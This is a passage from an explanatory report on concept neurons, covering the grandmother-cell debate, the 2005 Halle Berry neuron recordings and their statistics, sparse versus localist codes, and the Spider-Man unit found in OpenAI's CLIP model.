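# Concept neurons: the Halle Berry case and what it takes to confirm one in a deep network

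## Neurons, concepts and the idea of a grandmother cell

A concept neuron is a single neuron that represents one specific concept, such as a particular person, building or character. It becomes active when that concept appears in a picture, however the picture is drawn or lit, and is otherwise inactive. Neuroscientists have argued since the late 1960s over whether brains contain such neurons. More recently, computer scientists have asked the same about artificial neural networks, the layered mathematical functions behind modern image and language software.

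The "Halle Berry neuron", often confused with its best-known artificial counterpart, was a cell in a human brain. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded it through electrodes in the hippocampus of an epilepsy patient, where it fired for pictures of the actress and for her written name. The artificial counterpart is a Spider-Man neuron that Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) described in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. They found it in CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained to match images with their captions. *Multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's announcement of the paper, describes the Spider-Man neuron's "remarkable resemblance" to the Halle Berry neuron. In *Neuron Interpretation*, a set of course notes by Feucht and Bau (2024), Sheridan Feucht objects to the comparison, arguing that CLIP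 has to map images to high-level meanings to succeed at its training task, and that the brain finding is itself contentious.

In this report, a cell is a neuron in a brain, and a unit is an artificial neuron, which is much simpler.

### What a unit computes

A unit takes in a list of numbers and puts out one number, its activation. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed rule called the activation function:

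activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is the bias. Training sets the weights and bias, while engineers choose f. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.

Feucht and Bau work through a unit with the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The products are 0.068, −0.008 and 0.606, which add up to 0.666. ReLU passes this sum on unchanged because it is positive. The example has no bias. With a bias of −0.5 the same unit would output 0.166, and with a bias of −1 it would output zero, so a negative bias sets a threshold that the weighted sum must exceed for the output to be above zero.

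A layer is a set of units that usually share the same inputs, each with its own weights. The example has two more units in its layer, and for the same three inputs they put out 1.574 and 0. The three activations then become the inputs of the next layer, and this repeats up through the network. In an image model, the first layer works on pixel values and the last one produces the answer. An ordinary image classifier has one output unit for each category it can name, such as "dog" or "ski resort", so its last layer contains concept neurons by design. The claim at issue concerns the hidden layers in between, where engineers assign no meaning to any unit and training determines what each one responds to.

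The word "neuron" is somewhat ambiguous in convolutional networks, a common type of image model. In these networks, a filter slides across the image and produces a map of activations, one for each position. Some researchers call the filter with its map a neuron, while others call that a channel and use "neuron" for a single position in the map. Most work on concept neurons in image models treats the whole filter as the unit, so a researcher who wants one number per image has to summarize the map, for instance by its largest value or its average.

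This arithmetic produces some activation in a unit for every input and does not involve concepts such as Halle Berry. A unit "responds" to a concept if its activation is higher for inputs that show the concept than for inputs that do not. It "fires" when its activation is well above its usual value, and researchers choose how far above. In one study of a scene classifier that Feucht and Bau describe, the researchers looked only at the places in an image where a unit's activation was in its top 1 percent. A unit that seems to detect only snow under that cutoff may also have moderate activations for bed linen and clouds. The choice of inputs matters just as much, because a researcher who shows a unit only pictures of actors will not learn that it also fires for lighthouses.

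### From gnostic units to grandmother cells

In 1890 William James imagined a single "pontifical" cell at the top of perception, to which consciousness was attached and which all the other cells influenced. The physiologist Charles Sherrington rejected this idea in 1940 in favour of "a million-fold democracy" of cells. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the “Grandmother Cell”*, traces the more modest idea that one cell represents one perceived thing to a 1967 book by the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski.

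Konorski extrapolated from the work of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who had found cells in the visual cortex that respond to lines and edges. Cells at later stages were more selective for shape and less sensitive to where it appeared. Konorski supposed that this progression continued up to cells for faces, hands, emotional expressions and places, which he called gnostic units. He also knew of patients who had lost the ability to recognize faces after brain damage, and of monkeys with similar deficits after surgery, and concluded that gnostic units for the same kind of thing lie together in "gnostic fields". Much of this held up. Gross and his colleagues soon reported cells in the monkey's temporal cortex that fired selectively for hands and for faces.

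The name "grandmother cell" comes from a humorous story that Jerome Lettvin, who did not know of Konorski's proposal, told his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology around 1969. In the story, a neurosurgeon named Akakhi Akakhievitch finds some 18,000 cells that respond only to a mother, "whether animate or stuffed", in photographs, caricatures or upside down. His patient is Portnoy, the hero of Philip Roth's 1969 novel, whose mother dominates his life. After the surgeon removes all of these cells, Portnoy remembers his father, the red dress that walked around the house and the blintzes on Thursday nights, but he cannot say who wore the dress or cooked the blintzes. He still understands what a mother is but no longer remembers his own. Akakhievitch then moves on to grandmother cells.

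A grandmother cell, as Gross defines it, responds only to one specific, complex and meaningful stimulus. Many such cells may share the same stimulus, so the death of one or two would do no harm. Lettvin's story involves 18,000 cells, so critics who ask what happens when the one grandmother cell dies are attacking a position he never described.

In 1972 the British physiologist Horace Barlow argued that no single cell could capture everything in a percept, but that a small number of active cells would do it together. He called them cardinal cells, because cardinals rank below the pope and there are more of them. His paper *Single Units and Sensation* states as a dogma that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible.

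By then the joke had become a technical term, but no one had defined it precisely. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, points out that neuroscientists used it both for a cell that responds to *my* grandmother and for one that responds to *a* grandmother, and often mentioned the two side by side. Gross notes that even the most selective face cells in monkeys usually also fire, more weakly, for a variety of other faces, which suggests that a group of cells encodes each face together. On the strict definition, these are not grandmother cells.

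### Localist, sparse and distributed codes

The dispute between James's pope, Barlow's cardinals and Sherrington's democracy is about codes, meaning how many neurons it takes to represent one thing and how many things each neuron helps to represent. Suppose a system has to tell ten people apart using units that are either on or off.

A network that has to tell ten people apart could use a localist code, which gives each person their own unit and so takes ten units. It could also represent each person by a pair of units. Five units are enough for this, since there are exactly ten ways to pick two out of five, and each unit then belongs to four different people. Or it could number the people from 1 to 10 and write the numbers in binary on four units, which have sixteen possible patterns, so that person 7 is 0111 and person 8 is 1000. This is a distributed code, in which the whole pattern identifies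 the person. The last unit, for example, fires for persons 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Zimmer (2009), a science journalist, compares such a network to a stadium crowd that makes pictures by holding up coloured squares, where one spectator may hold up the same colour for many pictures.

| Code | Units needed for ten people | People for whom any one unit fires | People that 20 units could encode |
|---|---|---|---|
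| Localist (one unit each) | 10 | 1 | 20 |
| Pairs of units | 5 | 4 | 190 |
| Patterns over all units | 4 | 3 to 5 | 1,048,576 |

The pairs stand in for a sparse code, which Rolls and Treves (1990) define as one where a given stimulus activates only a small fraction of the neurons. Two units out of five is not a small fraction, but the example comes closer to a sparse code as the number of units grows. A thousand units have 499,500 pairs, and each person then activates 0.2 percent of the units.

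At that size, a sparse code is also easy to mistake for a localist one. Each of the thousand units fires for 999 people, so none is close to being a concept neuron. But if an experimenter shows the system 100 people picked at random, most units will fire for none of them. About nine in ten of the units that do fire will respond to exactly one person, which would make them look like grandmother cells.

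The obvious argument against localist codes is their low capacity. Földiák notes in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex* that they can represent only as many states as there are units, and rates their ability to generalize as nil, because a unit reserved for one person carries nothing over to a similar one. But learning is very fast, since linking a person to a response takes only a connection from that person's unit, and separate memories do not interfere. Localist codes can also represent several things at once, which fully distributed codes do badly. If persons 3 (0011) and 4 (0100) walk in together in the binary scheme, the active units are 0111, which is the code for person 7. Sparse codes fall in between on most of these measures, with high capacity, fast learning and room for a few things at a time. Földiák gives localist codes no tolerance for faults, though spare copies, like Lettvin's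 18,000 cells, would fix that by using still more units.

For a long time, many psychologists assumed that trained networks learn distributed codes. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) tested this in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* They trained small networks with one hidden layer to sort 500-bit patterns into ten classes, and counted a hidden unit as localist if its activations for one class did not overlap at all with its activations for the other nine. Usually between none and a tenth of the hidden units qualified. Localist units almost disappeared when the output layer had one unit per class, and disappeared entirely when the experimenters scrambled enough of the block of bits that members of a class shared. So training can produce localist units that nobody designed, at least when members of a class share a simple feature. Photographs of an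 actress share no such block of bits, so the result leaves open whether a network would learn localist units for them.

### Four claims of rising strength

"This unit is a Halle Berry neuron" can mean several things, and they call for different evidence.

The weakest criterion is correlation, meaning that the unit's activation is higher, on average, when the concept is present. In the binary scheme, the last unit correlates with person 7 because it fires every time person 7 appears and for only four of the other nine people, but it correlates equally well with persons 1, 3, 5 and 9. Any distributed code has many such units, so a researcher who looks for a unit that correlates with a given concept will nearly always find one.

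Detection further requires a threshold that the unit's activation exceeds for most inputs that show the concept and for few that do not, so that someone who saw only the activation could say with fair confidence whether Halle Berry was in the picture. A good detector can still make mistakes. Quian Quiroga and colleagues claimed roughly this for their cells, which they said responded to one individual "mainly, albeit not necessarily uniquely".

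The press went further. Less than two weeks after the paper came out, Blakeslee (2005), in *A Neuron With Halle Berry's Name on It*, told readers of the New York Times that any fan of the actress has "a Halle Berry cell or two", although one of the scientists, Christof Koch, warned in the same article that it was too soon to conclude that one neuron is dedicated to one object. Dedication in Koch's sense is exclusivity, meaning that the unit responds to the concept and to nothing else. If the unit also responds to every instance of the concept, it is a grandmother cell in the strict sense. Exclusivity can't be proved with a finite set of pictures, because the unit might still respond to some other picture, and a single such response would refute the claim. Gale and colleagues avoided this problem because their toy problem was small enough to test the network on every possible pattern. No one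 can do that with photographs, so a claim of exclusivity always applies to a particular range of inputs, and someone has to argue that the range is fair.

These three claims concern what makes the unit fire. The last claim is that the network uses the unit to represent the concept: later layers multiply the unit's activation by their own weights, and the result changes what the network outputs about Halle Berry. A perfectly selective unit fails this test if its outgoing weights are close to zero, because the rest of the network would run almost the same without it. Conversely, a unit that fires for ten unrelated things may matter a great deal to the output. A concept neuron in the full sense must therefore be both selective and used by the network.

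In Lettvin's story, the surgeon ran the right experiment: he removed the cells and checked that Portnoy had lost the concept of his mother and nothing else. This can't be done in a real brain. *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2016) argues against grandmother cells on the grounds that the literature contains no reported case of a person who lost the ability to recognize one single, highly familiar object. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if thousands of cells for one grandmother are scattered among cells for everything else, no stroke or injury would destroy only those. In an artificial network, a researcher can set one unit to zero, change nothing else and run the same pictures again.

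## The Halle Berry neuron: the recording of 2005 and the dispute over its meaning

Surgeons sometimes treat epilepsy by removing the patch of brain where the seizures start. When recordings from outside the skull don't locate this patch, they implant thin electrodes deep in the brain and wait for seizures, usually for seven to ten days. Quian Quiroga and colleagues worked with eight such patients. Doctors chose where to place the electrodes on clinical grounds alone. The team recorded from those in the hippocampus and three nearby areas: the amygdala, the entorhinal cortex and the parahippocampal gyrus. Neuroscientists call this region the medial temporal lobe, and people who lose it on both sides of the brain have great trouble forming new memories.

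Each electrode ended in a bundle of nine fine wires, eight of which picked up spikes, the brief electrical pulses that cells send out. One wire often picks up several cells at once, so software grouped the spikes by shape, and the researchers judged by eye whether each group came from one cell or a mixture. They recorded 993 signals, 343 from single cells and 650 from mixtures.

### How the experiment worked

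In earlier recordings the team had found a signal that responded only to three completely different pictures of Bill Clinton, and others that responded only to the Beatles, to *The Simpsons* or to the basketball player Michael Jordan. The 2005 experiment was a systematic search for more such signals.

The experiment began with a screening session, usually early in the morning. The patient lay in bed in front of a laptop and saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, some of which the researchers had chosen after interviewing the patient. Each picture appeared six times in random order, for one second each time. To make sure the patient paid attention, the researchers asked them to press a key to indicate whether each picture contained a human face.

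The researchers quickly analysed the data to find which pictures had drawn a response from at least one signal. In a testing session soon afterwards, they showed three to eight views of the subject of each of those pictures, varying things like clothing, size and angle. The 21 testing sessions lasted about half an hour each. On average, a session used 89 pictures, including several views each of 14 people or things and single pictures of other subjects.

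The researchers counted the spikes between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after each picture appeared and took the median over its six showings. To count as a response, this median had to be at least two spikes and more than five standard deviations above the signal's average before pictures appeared. The two-spike minimum matters because some of these cells are nearly silent. One cell that responded to the actress Jennifer Aniston averaged 0.02 spikes at baseline, and five standard deviations above that was only 0.82, so without the minimum a median of one spike would have counted as a response.

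A response to one photograph could be due to anything in that photograph. To test whether a signal depended on the person, the researchers used a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. They set a threshold number of spikes, then computed the share of the person's pictures that drew more spikes than the threshold (the hit rate) and the share of all other pictures that did (the false positive rate). They plotted the hit rate against the false positive rate as they lowered the threshold. The area under this curve is the chance that a random picture of the person drew more spikes than a random other picture, with ties counting as half. It is 1 if every picture of the person drew more spikes than all the other pictures, and about 0.5 if the signal is unrelated to the person.

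For each responsive signal, the researchers also drew 99 random sets of pictures, each as large as the set showing the person, and computed the area for each. They called a signal invariant only if the real area was larger than all 99, which would happen by chance about one time in a hundred.

The researchers tested a signal only on people to whom it had already responded, which may be a problem. This makes little difference for a signal that had responded to a single picture. If seven of 88 pictures show the person, about eight of the 99 random sets will contain that picture and tie with the real set, so the signal fails. But a signal that responded to just two of the seven pictures, and was otherwise silent, would pass slightly more than half the time. The test alone therefore doesn't show that a signal responded to most pictures of a person, and the areas are more informative.

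| Recorded signals | All | From single cells |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 993 | 343 |
| Responded to at least one picture | 132 | 64 |
| Invariant to a person or thing | 51 | 30 |
| Invariant to two people or things | 8 | 2 |

The areas for the 51 invariant signals ranged from 0.76 to 1.00, with a median of 0.94. A signal that responded to about half of a person's pictures and was otherwise silent would have an area of about 0.76, and one that responded to nearly nine in ten would have an area of 0.94. So most of the 51 signals responded to most pictures of their subject. Two other analyses of the same data gave 49 and 55 invariant signals.

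Thirty-eight of the 51 responded to people, six to landmarks (in one case to two buildings that the patient took for the same building), five to animals and two to food. On average, the responsive signals responded to only 2.8 percent of the pictures.

In 18 of the 21 sessions, the researchers also showed written names. Eight of the 132 responsive signals, or 6 percent, responded to a person or thing and to its name, but to no other name. The Halle Berry cell was one of the eight.

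### The cell that fired for Halle Berry

The cell was in the right anterior hippocampus of one patient. It fired for photographs of Berry and for a drawing of her, but not for other drawings. It fired for several pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, whom she had recently played in a film, but not for pictures of Catwoman that did not show Berry. It also fired for the written name "Halle Berry". Most of the spikes came between 300 and 600 milliseconds after the picture appeared. The cell was otherwise almost silent, averaging 0.06 spikes at baseline.

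Each of these pictures rules out a simpler explanation of the cell's responses. The cell fired for a drawing of Halle Berry, so it was not detecting something about a particular photograph. Nor was it detecting the Catwoman costume, because it did not fire for other women who wore it. It also fired for her written name, which has no visual features in common with her face. The researchers concluded that shared visual features could not explain the responses, and that the data were compatible with an abstract representation of her identity.

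The area under the curve was 0.99, so a randomly chosen picture of Halle Berry would draw more spikes than a randomly chosen picture of something else about 99 times in 100.

The evidence has two weak points. The paper mentions the control with other Catwomen in half a sentence and shows no data for it. And because of copyright, the journal printed similar pictures in place of the originals, so readers can't judge how much the pictures of Berry differed.

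The Jennifer Aniston cell, from a different patient, scored even higher, with an area of 1.00. It responded to all seven photographs of her alone and to none of the 80 other pictures. But those 80 included photographs of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt, which the researchers counted as pictures of something else. If those photographs count as pictures of her, the cell missed some instances of its concept, and by the strict definition it is not a grandmother cell even within this small set of pictures.

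### What about ninety pictures can show

Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim that any single cell codes uniquely for one thing. They noted that some signals responded to more than one person or object, and that the sessions were too short to explore more than a tiny portion of the pictures that might have driven a cell. Because they had found pictures that worked in so little time, they suspected that each cell responds to more than one class of images.

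The statistical rule of three makes the point about short sessions precise. If a cell responds to a share p of pictures of some kind, the chance that it stays silent for n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. So if a cell has responded to none of n pictures, you can be 95 percent confident that it responds to less than 3/n of similar ones.

For the 80 other pictures in the Aniston session, this gives an upper bound of 3/80, or nearly 4 percent. The Berry session was about the same size, so the bound would be similar for the Halle Berry cell even if it had responded to nothing else. By a common estimate, an adult can recognize 10,000 to 30,000 different things, and 4 percent of that is 400 to 1,200. So the experiment can't rule out that the Halle Berry cell responds to hundreds of other things.

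Even that bound is optimistic, because the rule assumes a random sample of pictures, and these weren't random. The researchers chose famous and familiar subjects, and in the testing sessions they mostly showed subjects that had already driven at least one signal. The 80 pictures also showed far fewer than 80 subjects. If they had shown only 13 other subjects from several angles each, the bound would be about 20 percent instead of 4.

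I think the argument from quick success is the strongest of the three. If each cell responded to exactly one of the 10,000 to 30,000 things that a patient knows, the chance that the 94 screening pictures included the right one would be between 0.3 and 0.9 percent. We would then expect between one and three of the 343 single cells to respond to any of the pictures.

In fact 64 did, and 30 of those passed the invariance test. *Grandmother Cells and Distributed Representations* also objects that these cells seem to be found too often to be true grandmother cells.

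A defender of grandmother cells could reply that the cells are not spread evenly over everything a person knows. If 94 pictures activated 64 of 343 cells, and each cell responded to only one subject, the cells would have to share a pool of about 500 subjects that included all those pictured. This is possible, since the researchers picked pictures of things the patients knew well. But then most of what a person can recognize would have no such cells.

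### How many things drive one cell

A year later, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) used this kind of reasoning to estimate a cell's sparseness, the fraction of all the things a person knows that the cell responds to. Quian Quiroga and two others from the 2005 team also worked on the paper. Sparseness is one in 10,000 for a grandmother cell in a person who knows 10,000 things, and about a half for a cell in a fully distributed code.

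They first treated every value of sparseness as equally likely. For each session, they calculated the probability of the observed number of responses under each value, then used Bayes' rule to get the probability of each value. Cells that stayed silent also count as evidence, which matters because most did. Averaged over 34 sessions with 1,425 recorded signals, the mean estimate was 0.54 percent and the most likely value was 0.23 percent. With a looser response criterion of three standard deviations instead of five, the mean rose to 1.2 percent.

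A cell that responds to 0.54 percent of 10,000 to 30,000 recognizable things would respond to roughly 50 to 150 of them, which is the source of the often-cited figure. Gale and colleagues cite it as the number of other images that would activate the Jennifer Aniston cell. This is slightly inaccurate, because Waydo and colleagues estimated an average over all the recorded signals, and they counted distinct things, each of which can appear in any number of images. The same sparseness implies that many cells respond to each thing. With about a billion cells in the medial temporal lobes, a typical picture would activate some five million.

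The estimate depends on the assumption that all cells are equally sparse, which doesn't fit the data very well. At 0.54 percent, a typical session should have had about 16 responsive signals. The sessions averaged about 8, but the number of pictures that drew a response was close to the prediction, so each responsive cell responded to more pictures than the model predicts.

In *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, Magyar and Collins (2014) dropped the assumption that all cells have the same sparseness. They used later recordings, with about 100 pictures per session, and counted how many signals responded to no pictures, one, two and so on. A single sparseness fit these counts extremely badly. For the hippocampus, a model with two groups of cells fit excellently, with 7 percent of cells responding to 2.6 percent of things and the other 93 percent responding to only 0.1 percent. The fit was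 poorer in the other areas, and worst in the parahippocampal cortex.

This changes the estimate for a cell like the Halle Berry neuron. By the same arithmetic, a cell in the small group would respond to 260 to 780 things and a cell in the large group to 10 to 30. If you show each cell 100 things, the chance of exactly one response is about 19 percent in the small group and 9 percent in the large one. But the large group has 13 times as many cells, so about six in seven of the cells with exactly one response would come from it. If the model is right, a hippocampal cell that responds to one person out of 100 things most likely responds to a few dozen things at most, which is below the earlier estimate of 50 to 150 but still more than one. The data can't separate groups that are close in sparseness, so the large group's 0.1 percent may be an average over cells that respond to fifty things and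 cells that respond to one.

Waydo and colleagues give reasons the true sparseness could be lower still. An electrode sits within range of over a hundred cells in parts of the hippocampus but usually picks up between one and five, so most cells may be silent for everything the researchers show. Patients also saw mostly familiar subjects, which may draw more responses than unfamiliar ones. The true figure could instead be higher if some of the silent cells have nothing to do with recognizing things and so don't belong in the calculation. Leaving out half of the silent cells raised the mean from 0.54 to 0.9 percent.

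They also consider another interpretation, in which the cells signal that something is familiar or recent. A cell might then respond to one or a few of perhaps hundreds of things that the memory system is tracking at the moment. That number is close to the pool of 500 that a defender of grandmother cells would need, but the cells would be tracking recent experience, and the pool might be different next month.

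Directly testing a single cell's selectivity is not feasible. By the rule of three, establishing that a cell responds to less than 0.1 percent of things requires testing about 3,000 different things. If each picture were shown six times for one second, a patient being monitored for seizures would have to watch for five hours without a break to test one cell.

### The argument over grandmother cells

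In 2008 Quian Quiroga and three colleagues published *Sparse but not "grandmother-cell" coding in the medial temporal lobe*. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers took the opposite view in 2009, arguing that brains do use grandmother cells to code for objects and concepts, and that neuroscientists reject the idea because they misunderstand how localist models behave. In 2010 David Plaut and James McClelland, who are known for distributed models of the mind, replied to him, as did Quian Quiroga with Gabriel Kreiman. Critics object to different steps in the argument for grandmother cells.

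Hardly anyone disputes that some cells respond to one person across very different pictures. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes a hippocampal cell that fired for three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and for her name, both written and spoken, and another in the entorhinal cortex that did the same for Saddam Hussein. The review *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* describes a cell that fired 45 percent of its spikes in a session in response to a single picture of Stonehenge. It is unclear how typical such cells are. Valdez, Papesh and colleagues point out in *Distributed representation of visual objects by single neurons in the human brain* that recordings in people and other primates have also found many neurons that each encode multiple objects.

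The next step is to infer that the neuron responds to only one person from the fact that it responded to only one of the people shown. The estimates above weaken this step the most. Bowers appealed to the plausibility of grandmother cells, but Barwich objects that arguing from what is empirically possible is too weak. The objection seems right, since the advantages of localist codes only explain why a brain might use them.

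The two sides disagree most about what it means when a cell responds to a second person or thing. The Oprah Winfrey cell also fired, less strongly, for the actress Whoopi Goldberg. A localist model can explain this. The network can have one unit for Winfrey and another for Goldberg, connected so that seeing one person partly activates the other's unit. Each unit still stands for one person, and the weaker response is a side effect of the connection. Bowers could therefore accept that a cell responds to dozens of things and still call it a grandmother cell for one of them.

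Plaut and McClelland's main objection was that this makes it hard to specify what a localist unit means. For example, *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) describes a hippocampal cell that responded to the inside and outside of an airplane and to Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the comedy *Airplane!*. You could call it an airplane cell that Nielsen activates by association, a Nielsen cell that airplanes activate, or a cell for the film. The recording fits all three descriptions, so to choose between them you would need to know what other cells do with the signal.

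Arruda and Quian Quiroga explain such cells differently. They think a group of cells, which they call an assembly, represents each person or thing, and the assemblies of associated things share some cells. If you meet two people at the same event, a cell in one person's assembly may start to fire for the other. Researchers have seen this happen within hours, after they showed patients a picture that made the cell fire, paired with one that had not. On this account, the second response is part of how the brain stores the link, and no cell is reserved for one person.

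Some of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. Magyar and Collins call a code local if the activity of one cell above a threshold indicates only one thing, and distributed if you need several cells to tell what is present. By this definition, a code in which each cell responds to 20 things is distributed, even though it is very different from the binary code for ten people in the previous section. Quian Quiroga and Kreiman argued in 2010 that localist and distributed codes lie on a continuum, and that measuring sparseness is more useful than sorting codes into types. But sparseness can also be defined in different ways. Another common measure, from Treves and Rolls, gives values of 30 to 40 percent for cells in this region. Magyar and Collins suspect that it mostly picks up variation in the cells' weak responses to many pictures, and largely misses their few strong ones.

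Finally, the argument needs the cells to matter for recognition. *Grandmother cells* (2016) cites a study in which Thomas, Van Hulle and Vogels recorded from the temporal cortex of monkeys and found neurons with sharp preferences for one category. Leaving these neurons out of the analysis did not change how well the rest could sort pictures into categories. This shows that the other neurons carried enough information for the task, but not that the monkeys' brains used them, because the selective neurons were removed only from the analysis and not from the brain.

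Evidence from patients is more informative about the Halle Berry cell. Quian Quiroga and colleagues note that people who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides generally perceive images normally. The best-known case is H.M., whose surgeon removed this region to treat his epilepsy. He could no longer form new memories, but he did about as well as other people on tests of perception and general knowledge. The cells also start to fire about 300 milliseconds after the picture appears, when much of the visual processing is over. The Halle Berry cell therefore probably had more to do with remembering her than with recognizing her face.

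### Recordings since 2024

If the cells serve memory, a cell that fires for a person may instead represent an episode in which that person took part, a possibility that Magyar and Collins raised. A cell for an evening at the cinema, for example, might fire for Halle Berry in any costume and for her name.

Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, tested this with nine patients. In each session they chose two people or places, usually ones that a cell had responded to in screening, and made up two stories about each. In one story, the patient travels to the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas and meets Jackie Chan. The patients learned the four stories and retold them from memory 10 to 15 times. Of 737 recorded signals, 33 responded more strongly to one of the two people or places, and only one of the 33 changed its response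 with the story. A computer program correctly identified the person or place from the signals 84 percent of the time, but the story only 46 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50.

The researchers used the same picture of the person in both stories, so a purely visual response would also have been stable across them. But the result held when patients retold the stories without seeing the picture. Of the 22 signals the researchers could follow during the retelling, 16 still distinguished the people or places, and none distinguished the stories.

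Quian Quiroga was the senior author of that study, so it's useful that a group in Bonn has found something similar. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, recorded 3,109 neurons in 16 patients. Each patient saw a question such as "Bigger?" or "Older?", then two pictures to compare. Of 597 neurons that distinguished between the pictures, 524 responded the same way whatever the question. Only 50 of the 3,109 neurons responded to a particular combination of picture and question. Exceptions were more common in the hippocampus, where the question affected about a fifth of the neurons that distinguished between pictures. On the whole, both studies favour the view that these cells represent people and things. Bowers and Quian Quiroga both accept that view, so the results don't decide between grandmother cells and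 a sparse code.

Experiments on graded responses come closer to settling the dispute. A strict grandmother cell would fire for Halle Berry and stay silent for everyone else, however similar. The 2005 experiment was a poor test of this because most of the other pictures had little to do with the one that had made the cell fire. In the experiment reported in the 2025 preprint *Semantic Tuning of Single Neurons in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, software analysed the spikes while the patient was watching, then chose new pictures according to how close they were in meaning to those that had already driven the cell. Responses fell off gradually with distance in meaning, most steeply in the hippocampus. Across all the recorded cells, a continuous map of meanings also explained the activity better than a division into categories.

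This fits earlier work. *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons* (Reber, Bausch and colleagues, 2019) reports 4,917 signals recorded while patients looked at 100 pictures from ten categories. A program trained to recognize the categories from some of the pictures could also categorize pictures it had not been trained on. It could not have done this if each cell responded to one thing and carried no information about similar things.

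Graded responses count against the all-or-none version of the grandmother cell and favour a sparse code in which neighbouring concepts share cells. They don't refute Bowers, who can treat the weaker responses as side effects. Distance in meaning also doesn't explain every case. Arruda and Quian Quiroga show a cell that fired for the actor Mr. T and for Dolph Lundgren, but not for Sylvester Stallone, although all three appeared in the *Rocky* films. Another fired for Jennifer Aniston and her co-star Lisa Kudrow, but not for the rest of the cast of *Friends*. Stallone is about as close in meaning to Mr. T as Lundgren is, so the patient's own associations seem a better explanation in these cases. Either similarity or association could explain the liquorice cell in *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain*. It fired for the smell, the picture and the written word, and also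 for the smell of anise, which is similar to liquorice and an ingredient of liquorice candy.

Other researchers object that many of these cells respond to how things look. According to *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, cells in the amygdala and hippocampus respond to faces or objects that fall within one region of a space of visual features. Such a cell would fire for most photographs of one actress, since they look alike, and also for strangers who resemble her.

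Arruda and Quian Quiroga criticize an earlier study of this type because it showed each picture only once and counted a response at two standard deviations above baseline, so many responses could be false positives. The 2005 experiment used six showings and a threshold of five standard deviations. They also note that the cells responded after about 440 milliseconds, which is late for visual processing.

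The written name is the better test, because the letters "Halle Berry" look nothing like her face. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, 314 signals responded to exactly one picture, and 86 of these also responded to the written name of what it showed. Visual similarity can't explain those 86, but it could still explain the other 228.

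## The Spider-Man and Donald Trump neurons in CLIP

In an artificial network, a researcher can record every unit for as many pictures as the computer has time to process, which removes the main limit on the 2005 experiment. Researchers found units for kinds of things early on. In 2012, Quoc Le and colleagues at Google trained a large network on unlabelled images from YouTube videos and found one unit that responded to human faces and another that responded to cats. Researchers found units for particular people later, mostly in networks that learn from pictures and words together.

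### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder, which turns a caption into a list of the same length. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million pictures with captions from the internet, as *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports. For each batch of N pictures and their N captions, training raises the similarity of the N real pairs and lowers that of the other N² − N possible pairings (*Machine Learning for Brain Disorders*, 2023).

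Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. CLIP multiplies the cosines by a learned scale factor and converts the results into shares that add up to 100 percent. Suppose a batch has three captions, and a picture of Spider-Man has a cosine of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.2 and 0.1 with the other two. With a scale factor of 10, the shares are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. Training then adjusts the weights of both encoders to raise the correct caption's share above 67 percent. It does the same for each caption, comparing it with the three pictures.

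This rule gives some reason to expect units that respond to a person in any medium. Goh and colleagues approximate the last step of the matching as a sum, ignoring where things are in the picture:

match score ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

The a's are the activations of the units near the end of the image encoder, and the v's are weights that depend on the caption. On the internet, a photograph of a man in a Spider-Man costume, a panel from a Spider-Man comic and a lunchbox with his name on it are all likely to have captions that mention Spider-Man, so their weights should be similar. To score well, all three pictures need high activations in the units with large positive weights.

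The response to the written name may have a more direct cause. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) discusses captions that repeat words visible in the picture. A network can match such a caption to its picture by recognizing the text, without having learned anything about the person.

Feucht and Bau note that Goh and colleagues only imply the exact reasons for these units. The closest Goh and colleagues come to an explanation is that networks trained on text tend to learn abstract features for topics, so for the outputs of the two encoders to match, either the text encoder has to give these features up or the image encoder has to build visual equivalents. They also looked at an earlier version of CLIP that learned to predict the text of captions instead of matching captions to pictures, and its features seemed similar. This suggests that the captions matter more than the matching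 rule.

None of this explains why a concept should end up in a single unit. The match score is a sum, so ten units that each contribute 1 add as much to it as one unit that contributes 10. Captions can explain why CLIP treats a photograph and a comic of Spider-Man alike, but a code spread over many units could also treat them alike.

### What unit 244 responds to

Goh and colleagues examined the image encoders of four CLIP models and concentrated on RN50x4, a mid-sized convolutional network whose last convolutional layer has about 2,560 units. For a first look at a unit, they used feature visualization, which generates an image that activates the unit as strongly as possible, and dataset examples, the real images that activate it most. They also rendered English words as images and recorded which ones activated the unit most.

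Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh found the Spider-Man unit, number 244, by looking through dataset examples. The team looked at what each unit fired for and then named it, rather than starting with a list of characters and searching for a unit for each. Naming units this way makes striking cases easy to find in a layer of this size.

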